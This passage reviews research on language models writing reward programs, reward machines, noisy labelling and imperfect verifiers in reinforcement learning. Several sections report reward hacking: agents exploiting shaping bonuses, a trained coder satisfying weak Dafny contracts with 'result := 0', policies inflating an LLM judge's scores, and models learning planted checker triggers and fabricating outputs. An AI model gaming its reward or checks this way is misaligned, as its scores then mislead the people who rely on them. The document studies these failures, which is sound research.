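The prompts that Wang and colleagues used do not require the programs to take this form, so the programs have no such guarantee. One can sometimes be added afterwards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to do this for exploration bonuses, by defining the potential as the bonus the agent can still expect to collect under its current policy.

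### Sending training results back to the model

The alternative to a guarantee is to train briefly and have the language model revise the program based on the results. Wang and colleagues propose a method in which an agent trains on each draft for 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the search stops. Otherwise, the model receives its code, the success rate, the average reward, a list of common errors and any specific warnings that apply.

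An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning of reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the warning is that the shaping may be too weak. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains on the final program for 3,000 episodes.

In the run whose first draft reached 29% success, the model replaced the bonus for holding the key with one for getting further across the grid, and success in practice rose to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and the door raised it to 78%. The last revision dropped the exploration bonuses and added a penalty for standing still too long, and the final agent reached 99%.

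The next table shows average success rates over about ten runs, along with several controls:

| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written by hand | 100.0% | 29.2% |
| One draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One draft, trained for as many episodes as refinement uses | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three separate drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised from the numbers alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
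| Revised from the numbers and the list of common errors | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised from the numbers, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Neither extra training nor a second attempt based only on the numbers explains the improvement on Door Key. On KeyCorridor, revising from the numbers alone did worse than keeping the first draft.

Most of the gain seems to come from the list of common errors, which is the same in every prompt. The specific warnings added another 10 and 16 points, but differences of that size could be due to chance. On Door Key, one of the ten runs without warnings ended at 1% success, while the other nine averaged about 97%.

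Keeping the best of three draft programs worked nearly as well on Door Key because a bad program did badly with every random seed, so a short practice run could identify it. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five programs and five seeds, and estimated that the choice of program accounted for 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%).

Reward code also made agents do worse on some tasks. In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, agents without shaping succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 38% for one draft and 54% after refinement. In FourRooms, agents without shaping did better than agents trained with any of the shaped rewards, including the one written by hand.

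### Stronger models and better prompts

Comparing one draft with refinement isn't entirely fair, because only refinement included the list of common errors. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that gave both methods the same full interface description and advice. They also added two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each pair of figures comes from ten runs that started from identical first drafts.

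| Model | Task | One draft | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even Opus 5's improvement on KeyCorridor came from four runs, while the other six didn't change. Better instructions alone raised the scores of Haiku's first drafts by about 21 points on both tasks, although these were separate experiments. So documentation may account for much of the improvement that seems to come from diagnosis in the headline results.

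Stronger models wrote better first drafts on average, but their drafts for KeyCorridor were still unreliable. DeepSeek also produced 29 revisions that the validator rejected, all for errors that are easy to catch. Fourteen contained no extractable function, eleven imported forbidden libraries, and the other four returned the wrong kind of value or used an undefined name.

A simpler search did as well as diagnostic refinement with the same number of calls and episodes. Haiku wrote two drafts, then two revisions of the better one based only on the numbers, and the agent trained on the best program overall. This search averaged 98.4% on Door Key and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, both higher than the averages for diagnostic refinement, though again the differences could be due to chance.

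### When the diagnosis is wrong

The warnings can mislead the model. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward-hacking warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They think the warning had flagged programs that worked but hadn't yet produced many successes.

That experiment had only three runs per condition, so its numbers are weak evidence, as another of its results shows. Success on KeyCorridor was 71% with a third warning, about stalled learning, and 18% without it. But this warning requires more than 1,000 practice episodes and the practice runs had 500, so it could never have fired.

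The clearest failure was in two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner, and Hopper, a one-legged robot that hops. In both, the agent is normally rewarded at every step, mostly for moving forward, and there is no success condition. The software therefore recorded a success rate of zero alongside average rewards in the thousands for HalfCheetah, which looks like reward hacking. A reward-hacking warning appeared in every round, and Haiku responded by removing parts of the reward that had been helping.

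With 1,600 episodes in total, Hopper agents trained on the standard reward reached an average return of 882, while those trained on refined rewards reached 525. Wang and colleagues then replaced the warning with one based on whether the return is falling or has stalled. The false alarms stopped, but the results didn't clearly improve. Hopper mainly needed longer training rather than changes to the reward code.

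### Watching the agent

Success rates and average rewards can also fail to show what an agent is doing. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, writes several reward programs and trains an agent on each. It then watches videos of the trained agents, scores each subtask, describes what went wrong and revises both the subtasks and the best program. This repeats for five rounds.

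In a comparison with Eureka, which works from reward statistics, the video system used the same model and training budget. The two had similar success rates on twelve tabletop tasks, 0.90 and 0.87. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, the video system scored higher than Eureka for following the instruction (0.70 against 0.47) but had a lower success rate (0.42 against 0.52).

Eureka sometimes succeeded at tasks in unwanted ways. For example, a humanoid was supposed to push a package to a target while staying in contact with it, but it threw the package there instead.

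On the same task, an early reward program from the video system led the humanoid to lean its torso against the box and push. This moved the box to the target every time but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. GPT-5 detected the posture in the videos and changed the code so that forward movement earned no reward unless both hands touched the box. By the last round, the score had risen to 0.68.

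In a separate test on this task and one tabletop task, Lee and colleagues added the system's components to Eureka one at a time. Starting each round from the best agent so far raised the instruction score from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the videos then raised it to 0.82, and success rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

These scores deserve some caution because GPT-4.1 assigned them, also from videos, and models of this kind are imperfect judges. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed robot tasks on which the best of thirteen such detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The published instruction for the package example also doesn't mention hands. GPT-5 added them when it wrote the subtasks, so part of the improvement may be a closer match to GPT-5's own reading of the task.

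This feedback takes a lot of computation. For each humanoid task, the system trains eight agents in each of five rounds, for ten million steps each, or 400 million steps in total for one reward program. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organizes the drafts in a search tree, allows up to 80 reward functions per search on one set of robot tasks. Diagnostic refinement needs at most four calls to the model and 4,500 short episodes, but its tasks are much simpler.

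It isn't clear that the more elaborate searches are worth the added complexity. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several methods on four collections of simulated control tasks, with equal amounts of feedback and training. A combination of a few simple design choices performed significantly better than the earlier methods in the comparison.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a small version of Eureka's search with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, using two rounds of two candidates. The agent also builds the task environment and the evaluator that scores the results, so a misunderstanding of the task could end up in both the reward and the evaluator.

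### Which errors a solver could find

A solver could find flooding without any training, but the obvious query, which searches for a run that never reaches the goal and still collects a reward of more than 1, can miss it. Within the 24 actions that Potteiger and colleagues allow, the bonus of 0.05 per step can reach 1.2, so the solver would find a counterexample. The bonus of 0.02 per forward action can reach only 0.48, so the program that led the agent to walk in circles would pass.

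A better query checks whether any loop back to the same state earns a positive total reward, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues prohibit for reward machines. The agent can circle a small square with four forward moves and four turns and earn 0.08, so eight actions are enough to expose the fault.

The solver's state has to include any data the reward program stores between steps. Otherwise, the solver will treat a one-time bonus as repeatable. Programs that read the step counter have to be handled separately because the counter never returns to an earlier value.

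Interface errors vary more in how they can be caught. An ordinary code check can find a reference to a fact that doesn't exist. To catch a wrong action number, the solver needs a rule about effects, such as "the program gives the pick-up bonus exactly when the agent goes from empty-handed to holding the key". A program that gave the bonus for action 4, which is "drop", would break this rule.

A solver mostly cannot detect weak shaping. It can confirm that a bonus is positive and that some run earns it, but a bonus of 0.001 meets both conditions. Whether 0.1 is enough depends on the learning algorithm, the number of episodes and how often an untrained agent happens to reach the key.

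The leaning humanoid would be even harder to catch, because a solver would need a model of how a body and a box push on each other and a rule that only the hands may touch the box. The instruction was to maintain contact, so a literal translation into logic would have accepted a torso pressed against the box.

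## Connecting formal symbols to what the agent sees

Suppose a robot has to close a drawer, and its reward machine gives a reward of 1 when the proposition *closed* becomes true. A solver can prove that no run receives the reward while *closed* stays false. During training, though, a labelling function sets the value of *closed*, perhaps from a camera image. If it outputs *closed* for a drawer that is still a centimetre open, the robot gets the reward even though the formula and the proof are both correct, and a capable agent will learn to leave the drawer there.

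The solver can't detect this because it treats *closed* as a true/false variable whose value comes from the environment model. The query doesn't include the code or neural network that will set the value in training, so the problem remains even if the environment model describes the drawer perfectly. Potteiger and colleagues largely avoid it because GPT-5's formulas read positions and door states directly from the simulator, and Z3 reasons about the same variables. A robot with a camera doesn't have these variables.

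### Labels from the simulator's code

The Python labelling functions that GPT-4o writes in ARM-FM also read the simulator's data. For Door Key, Creus Castanyer and colleagues publish three main ones:

- "has_key" returns true if the agent is carrying an object of type "key".
- "is_door_in_env_open" searches every cell and returns true if it finds an open door.
- "at_goal" returns true if the object in the agent's cell is the goal.

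These labels contain no random errors, but a function can still compute something other than what its name suggests. The door function is correct in Door Key because there is only one door. In LockedRoom, it would return true as soon as the agent opened any door. For a task with two locked doors, GPT-4o defined "entered_goal_room" as the agent being in the leftmost five columns of the grid, so the function works only if the goal room is on the left.

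A solver could catch such mistakes if someone translated the Python into logic, because the code reads the same kind of data that an environment model contains. The solver would check whether "entered_goal_room" can be true while the agent is in another room.

### Labels learned from examples

Ground-Compose-Reinforce, by Li and colleagues, learns the labelling function from recorded runs in which every state already has the correct labels. They tested it in two environments, GeoGrid and DrawerWorld. GeoGrid is an eight-by-eight grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours, and its data was 5,000 runs of 100 random actions. DrawerWorld has a simulated robot gripper, two drawers and three boxes, and the researchers steered the gripper themselves to record 350 runs.

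A neural network learns to output yes or no for each proposition, such as "the agent is on a red object". The agent can then train on any reward machine that uses these propositions. The machine turns the network's outputs into rewards, and the agent never sees the true reward.

When scored with the true labels, the agents always completed a GeoGrid task that required three triangles in order. They averaged 0.94 out of 1 on a task that required all six objects in a set order of colours. In DrawerWorld, they averaged 0.61 on finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer.

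For comparison, Li and colleagues trained another network on the same data to predict each task's reward directly. In DrawerWorld, agents trained on its predictions earned high rewards from the network but almost none under the true labels.

The system also uses the recorded runs to train estimates of how close the agent is to making each proposition true or false. For "A or B", it takes the larger of the two estimates, and for "A and B" the smaller. It uses the combined estimates as a potential for reward shaping, and without them the agents learned nothing in DrawerWorld. The rule for "and" can overestimate how close the agent is. For example, an agent between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, even if the red triangle is on the far side of the grid. Li and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term because this worked better,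 but without it, shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

The task in these experiments is easier than labelling camera images. In DrawerWorld, the network takes as input 78 numbers that give the positions of the objects and the gripper. The correct labels in the data came from a hand-written labelling function, so in an environment without one, people would have to label the runs.

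### Labels from images

RM-VLM, which Parac and Ardon published in November 2026, uses a vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, to label images. For each proposition, Gemma receives a question, frames from a recorded run, and two reference images, one where the proposition is true and one where it is false. A smaller network learns from Gemma's answers and supplies the labels when the trained agent acts.

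In GeoGrid, 99.6% of Gemma's labels were correct. In a simulated robot scene with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube, the accuracy varied widely:

| Proposition | Frames in which it is true | Correct labels | True cases found | "True" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
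| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 40.3% | 42.8% |

The locks are easy to label because the handles turn red when locked. The window labels are less accurate than answering "not fully open" for every frame, which would have been right 63.9% of the time. The drawer figures imply that Gemma labelled a closed drawer as open about a third of the time.

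### How small errors add up

Even a much more accurate labelling function can produce a false label during an episode. Suppose it outputs *closed* for an open drawer 2% of the time, and its errors at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one false label in 50 steps is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Over the 190 steps of a LockedRoom episode, it is about 98%.

One false label can move a reward machine into the wrong state, which may have no edge back. Keeping the chance of any false label below 5% over 50 steps requires an error rate of about 0.1% per step. A behaviour tree is less vulnerable to this because it rechecks its conditions at every tick.

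False labels matter most for rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an agent looking for coffee, which is in two of a grid's 108 cells. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is there. When the sensor detects coffee, the probability that there is any is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

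With coffee in only one cell, the same calculation gives 0.48, so a detection would be wrong slightly more often than right.

Parac and Ardon measured how errors build up by flipping correct GeoGrid labels at random. "Naive" tracking treats every label as true. "Belief" tracking, which the next part explains, keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. These are the results for the task with all six objects:

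| Chance of flipping each label | Episodes in which naive tracking had the wrong machine state | Success, naive | Success, belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

On a second task, which forbids triangles, a 2% flip rate lowered success to 0.70 with naive tracking and 0.85 with belief tracking. Each step has five labels that can flip, but many flips probably have no effect because they don't match any edge out of the machine's current state, which may be why success didn't fall further. For example, a false "red" doesn't by itself trigger an edge that requires "red and triangle".

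### Belief over machine states

A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state the reward machine might be in. After each new label, the tracker calculates how well each possible explanation fits that label.

For example, a machine might have two states, "still to close" and "closed", and pay 1 for moving from the first to the second. At each step, an open drawer has a 1% chance of becoming closed, and it then stays closed. The labelling function outputs *closed* for 95% of closed drawers and 2% of open ones. The belief starts with all its probability on "still to close".

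The first label is *closed*. There are two explanations:

- The drawer has just closed and the label is right: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095.
- The drawer is still open and the label is wrong: 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198.

Dividing each number by their sum gives a 32% probability that the drawer is closed and 68% that it is open. Naive tracking would have moved to "closed" with certainty.

If the second label is also *closed*, there are three explanations:

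- The drawer closed at the first step: 0.324 × 0.95 = 0.308.
- It closed at the second step: 0.676 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.006.
- It is still open and both labels are wrong: 0.676 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.013.

The drawer is closed in the first two cases, so the probability of "closed" rises to 96%. If the second label is "not closed" instead, the same method lowers that probability to 2.5%.

In general, if b(u) is the current probability of machine state u, the new probability of state u′ is proportional to

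Σᵤ b(u) Σ_L P(L | u) · [δᵤ(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L)

Here L is a possible set of true labels and L̃ is the set the labelling function produced. P(L | u) is how likely L is in state u. The square bracket is 1 if L moves the machine from u to u′ and 0 if it doesn't. P(L̃ | L) comes from the labelling function's error rates.

In RM-VLM, the agent's reward is the change in the expected reward so far. In the example, the first *closed* label adds 0.32 and the second adds another 0.63. If the second label is *not closed*, the agent loses 0.30, so a single false alarm leaves it with only 0.02.

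A second look doesn't help with momentary events, such as standing on a red object for one step, so RM-VLM also uses known facts about the environment. Every GeoGrid object has both a colour and a shape. In one example, the agent has to reach a red object. If the labels include "red" but no shape, the belief stays 94% on the starting state, because a colour without a shape is impossible and the label is probably a mistake. If the labels are "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent has succeeded rises to 84%.

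The method depends heavily on these facts. An earlier kind of belief tracking, which leaves them out, never succeeded on the six-object task at a 2% flip rate. The method also needs roughly correct error rates. At a 5% flip rate, success fell from 0.52 to zero when the assumed error rate was twice the true rate.

### Training on the robot tasks

Parac and Ardon trained agents for the robot scene on 1,000 recorded runs, without letting them act in the environment during learning. Experts wrote the reward machines and propositions, so the results isolate the effect of the labels and don't test the whole pipeline from English to policy.

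| Task | Gemma's labels, naive | Gemma's labels, belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Belief tracking made up for the labelling errors in every task except "Close and lock both" (Close+Lock). Parac and Ardon point out that only this task requires recognizing a closed drawer and window. But the agent still scored 0.98 at opening both, which depends on the same unreliable labels, perhaps partly because opening them is easy to learn from the recordings. An agent that imitated the recorded runs, without any reward, succeeded 60% of the time at opening both and 9% at Close+Lock.

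The learning algorithm also mattered. Another algorithm reached 0.92 on Close+Lock with the same kind of reward from Gemma's labels, although it did worse on both cube tasks. The gap between 0.53 and 0.97 therefore reflects how much the labels hurt one algorithm, whose results varied considerably between random seeds.

The comparison with naive tracking is also slightly uneven, because the belief version used reward machines with extra states, such as "unlocked", that the naive version didn't have. These states prevented a false "drawer open" from completing the task while the drawer was still locked.

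RM-VLM still did much better than asking Gemma to judge the whole task at once. Agents trained on those judgements succeeded 9% of the time on Close+Lock and never on the task with the cube and window.

### When errors repeat

The 64% figure assumes that labelling errors are independent across frames, but often they aren't. If a shadow makes an open drawer look closed in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. If the label is either wrong in all 50 frames or right in all of them, the chance of a false label is the same as for a single frame.

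Labeling errors that recur in the same situations can be worse for a learning agent than independent errors. An error rate of 2% might mean that the labels are always wrong in 2% of situations. If the false label earns a reward, the agent has a reason to seek out those situations, and the error rate during training can rise far above 2%.

Belief tracking doesn't prevent this if it treats each label as new evidence. In the drawer example, a third false *closed* label would raise the belief to 99.9%. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with a robot that mines gold but can't reliably tell it from pyrite. The robot estimates a 30% chance that one cell contains gold. Digging there twice should leave the estimate unchanged, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. A tracker that treats the digs as independent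 raises the estimate to 51% after two digs and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs.

Agents trained with this tracker dug repeatedly in the same cell. In another task, an agent that had to check whether three kitchen chores needed doing often stayed in the entrance hall while its belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising. Naive tracking led to a different failure in a driving task, where an agent with only a forward-facing camera often reversed through red lights it couldn't see.

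These agents received the true reward during training, and the labels only helped them keep track of the task. In RM-VLM and Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the labels also determine the reward, so a repeated labelling error can cause the agent to be rewarded for the wrong behaviour.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training a network to estimate the machine's state from the entire history. The network can learn that a second dig in the same cell adds no information. In all four environments, agents using this network did about as well as agents with the true labels. But training the network requires runs marked with the true machine state, and it works for only one reward machine.

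Prob-IRM, a method from Parac and colleagues, learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. It samples several possible clean versions of each run, then searches for a simple machine that explains most of them, giving less weight to the unlikely ones. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents given handcrafted machines. However, the method assumes that the agent can always detect without error whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

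RM-VLM also needs some true information, because Parac and Ardon estimate Gemma's error rates by comparing its labels with correct ones on a set of runs. None of these methods can correct the labels using the labels alone.

### Translation was more reliable than labelling

Gemma was much better at writing reward machines than at recognizing an open window. When it also wrote the propositions, 114 of its 120 machines matched the expert's version in a comparison covering sequences of up to 15 labels, and the other six were malformed. With the experts' propositions, all 120 matched.

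This depended on prompting Gemma to write a separate small machine for each independent part of the task. A program then combined the machines. When Gemma had to write one machine for the whole task, it failed all ten times on three of the four robot tasks, in which the agent can complete the parts in any order.

Other models show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o3 to translate each of their four GeoGrid tasks five times. All twenty of o3's machines were correct. Fifteen of GPT-4o's were correct, and the other five each had one wrong transition. In ARM-FM's tests of open models, Mistral-Small was better at writing valid reward machines than correct labelling code.

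The translation tasks were fairly easy, though. A typical instruction was to pick up "a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order", which already lists the machine's steps. Each environment needed only about five propositions. The prompts also described physical constraints, such as having to unlock the drawer before opening it, and gave advice on how to build the machine. They fixed the rewards at 0 for intermediate steps and 1 for finishing, so Gemma never had to set the sizes of intermediate rewards.

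Parac and Ardon also made labelling easier by drawing the robot arm as transparent so it wouldn't hide the objects. A stronger vision model might still label the drawer and window correctly. A vaguer instruction, such as "tidy the desk", would be a harder test of translation, because the language model would first have to choose which propositions define a tidy desk.

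## What training does with a flawed specification

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when every label is correct, if the specification accepts something nobody wanted. The most detailed evidence on how this happens comes from language models trained to write code, where a formal verifier or a set of tests determines the reward.

### Learning to write verified programs

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task has an English description and a contract. The contract's "requires" clauses state what the program may assume about its inputs, and its "ensures" clauses state what must be true of the result. The model writes the body of the program, and the verifier uses an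 SMT solver to try to prove that the body meets the contract for every permitted input.

Unlike Z3 in the reward-tree pipeline, which works only before training, the solver here is part of the reward program and runs on every attempt:

- A program that the verifier accepts earns 1.
- A program that builds but fails verification earns 0.1.
- Anything else earns 0.

Tan also guarded against obvious cheating. A program received no reward if it changed the contract, turned off verification, or added a false assumption, from which the verifier could prove anything.

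The training method compares attempts at the same task. The model writes eight programs, and each program's advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its own reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

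As a result, the model learns mostly from weak contracts early in training, because they are the easiest to satisfy. Leaving aside the partial reward for building, suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. The chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 8% for a hard task that the model solves once in 100 attempts, and over 99% for a weak contract that it satisfies half the time.

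Tan trained on 618 tasks and held back 265 for validation. Before training, the average validation reward was 0.022. It peaked at 0.581 after 430 training steps and fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the reward on the training tasks rose to 0.752.

### What the model had learned

To find out where the gains came from, Tan examined the model's programs for five validation tasks, which the training software had logged throughout the run. One task was about packing cowbells, and its contract required only that the result be at least 0. The model's entire program was "result := 0", which provably met the contract but didn't solve the problem.

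Another task was to compute how much of a farm's area remains usable. Its contract included a helper function that computes a × b − a − b + 1 from the two side lengths, and required the result to equal the helper's output. The model just called the helper. In other cases, the contract contained a true/false test that revealed the answer, and the model branched on it.

Tan calls all of this specification hacking, but the two examples differ. Returning 0 is wrong, whereas calling the helper gives the right area for every input if the helper is correct, so it might satisfy someone who only wanted the program. But the model earned full reward without working anything out, so the score overstates how well it can program.

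Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the rise to 0.581 came from such shortcuts. Some of the improvement was probably real, because the model also had a lot to learn about Dafny. A program that merely builds earns 0.1, so the untrained model's average of 0.022 means that at most 22% of its programs built and passed the checks against cheating.

### Who wrote the contracts

The tasks come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing how well language models write verified code. The first run used only the part based on APPS, a set of Python problems with no formal contracts. Language models wrote the contracts in Dafny, in a process that set a generating model against a judging model. The weak contracts therefore have much the same origin as GPT-5's formulas for the reward tree.

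Bursuc and colleagues also read a random sample of translated specifications and found a handful with trivial solutions. They attribute these partly to details lost in translation and partly to incomplete human-written specifications.

Bursuc and colleagues produced 883 APPS tasks in Dafny, of which 677 passed checks for compilation, formatting and quality. They used only those 677 in their own experiments, but released the other 206 for purposes such as research on repairing specifications. The first Dafny run used 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks, which also add up to 883, so it appears to have included the 206 rejected tasks. Leaving them out might have removed some of the loopholes.

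### Fewer loopholes, lower rewards

After finding the shortcuts, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 usable Dafny tasks in the benchmark on difficulty, how faithful their contracts were, and how much of the answer the contracts gave away. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 tasks. The filter kept only 29% of the APPS tasks, compared with 58% of those from other sources, which include existing collections of verified programs.

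The table compares the first run with two runs on the filtered tasks:

| Tasks | Model size | Attempts per task | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, unfiltered | 7 billion parameters | 1 | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered | 7 billion | 1 | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered | 30 billion | Up to 4, with the verifier's error messages | 0.054 | 0.325 | 0.311 |

The first two rows give the average reward on held-out tasks, and the last row gives the share of tasks the model solved within four attempts.

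Shortcuts may have inflated the score in the first row, which could explain the drop in the second. But the filter also removed easy tasks, the mix of sources changed, and the model had to write its answers in a stricter format. Scoring the first model on the filtered tasks would be a cleaner test.

The thesis's abstract describes the change from 0.097 to 0.311 as an improvement in the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two figures aren't comparable, because the second model is about four times as large and has up to four attempts, and the first figure is an average reward that includes partial credit for programs that only build. The gap is also smaller between the two models' best results, 0.247 and 0.325, than between these final ones. Tan warns against treating the comparison as a test of the verifier's feedback alone. In the larger model's logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes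 came on the first attempt, before the model had seen any feedback.

### Random and persistent errors

A contract that accepts "return 0" causes a persistent error, because the verifier accepts the same wrong program every time. Much of the research on unreliable checkers studies random errors, which the experimenter redraws on each attempt. A small calculation shows why these two kinds of error can have very different effects.

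Suppose that before training, 2% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, 10% use a certain shortcut, and 88% are wrong in some other way. One checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of attempts. Another makes no mistakes except that it always accepts the shortcut. At the start, both are wrong about 10% of attempts. The expected rewards are:

| Attempt | Share at the start | Perfect checker | Random errors | Persistent error |
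|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Otherwise wrong | 88% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With random errors, a correct program still earns 0.8 more on average than any wrong one. The signal is weaker and noisier than with a perfect checker, but it points the same way, so more training can make up for much of the noise. In general, if the checker accepts a wrong program with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, the difference in expected reward is

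(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

When both error rates are 15%, correct programs receive 0.7 more reward on average than wrong ones. This gap falls to zero when both rates reach 50%, and above that wrong programs receive more than correct ones.

With the persistent error, the correct program and the shortcut both receive a reward of 1. If training multiplies the probability of each kind of attempt by a factor that depends only on its reward, both become more common at the same rate, and the ratio stays at five shortcuts to every correct program. Once the other attempts have disappeared, 83% of programs use the shortcut and 17% are correct. The average reward is then 1, and because all the attempts in a group score the same, the rewards provide no signal for further learning.

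The outcome is worse if correct programs are harder to verify than the shortcut. A Dafny program with a loop usually needs invariants, extra statements that help the verifier complete its proof, while "return 0" needs none. If genuine attempts pass only 70% of the time, their average reward is 0.7 against the shortcut's 1, so their share shrinks towards zero and the model gets worse at the real task as its reward rises.

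### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on Qwen3 8B, which learned to solve Python problems from MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks with three tests each. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts at the same problem. This reverses every advantage in the group, so the expected advantage is

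(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

which still has the right sign when p is below one half.

Other papers usually cite this experiment as showing tolerance of up to 15% noise. The average reward late in training, measured with correct tests, was within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result of 0.890 at every tested noise rate up to 20%. At 30% the loss was 2 points, and at 40% performance fell substantially. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems and a few runs for each setting. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

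Errors that affected individual attempts did more damage than errors that reversed whole groups, probably because they scramble the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups lowered the best reward from 0.900 to 0.891. Reversing all the results for randomly chosen attempts lowered it to 0.864, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.854.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. The review includes a mathematical model from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues), in which the trained model improves when 1 − a − b is positive, drifts when it is zero, and collapses when it is negative.

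Random errors in the reward can do more than slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that two small Qwen models trained on school maths problems with such errors remain less accurate than when trained without them, even with many more attempts per problem. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model still reached 72% on a maths benchmark, against 76% without noise, after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%.

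These experiments leave out persistent errors, a limitation Plesner and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. The team came closer to including such errors when it replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best true reward was 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, the true reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. This pattern would be expected if the model being trained had learned to raise the judge's scores without writing better programs, although the researchers caution that they did not identify any particular trick.

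### Errors planted on purpose

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted persistent errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The two models they trained got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with a correct checker.

In one test, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with "Certainly!" and then work through the sum much as before. Improvement stopped once nearly every answer earned the reward. When the accepted word was "python", training collapsed. The models wrote Python-like code and made up its output, giving −33.05 in one example where the answer was 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

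To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token phrases as triggers. They recorded how common each was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average by the true reward:

| | Better answers than average | Worse answers than average |
|---|---|---|
| **Phrase is common at first** | Training tends to level off early. | Training collapses. |
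| **Phrase is rare at first** | The phrase can spread along with correct answers, and training levels off. | The phrase dies out and does no harm. |

The initial error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. One checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and training levelled off. A stricter version accepted near misses on only one side, such as those that were too high. It made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models to err consistently in one direction.

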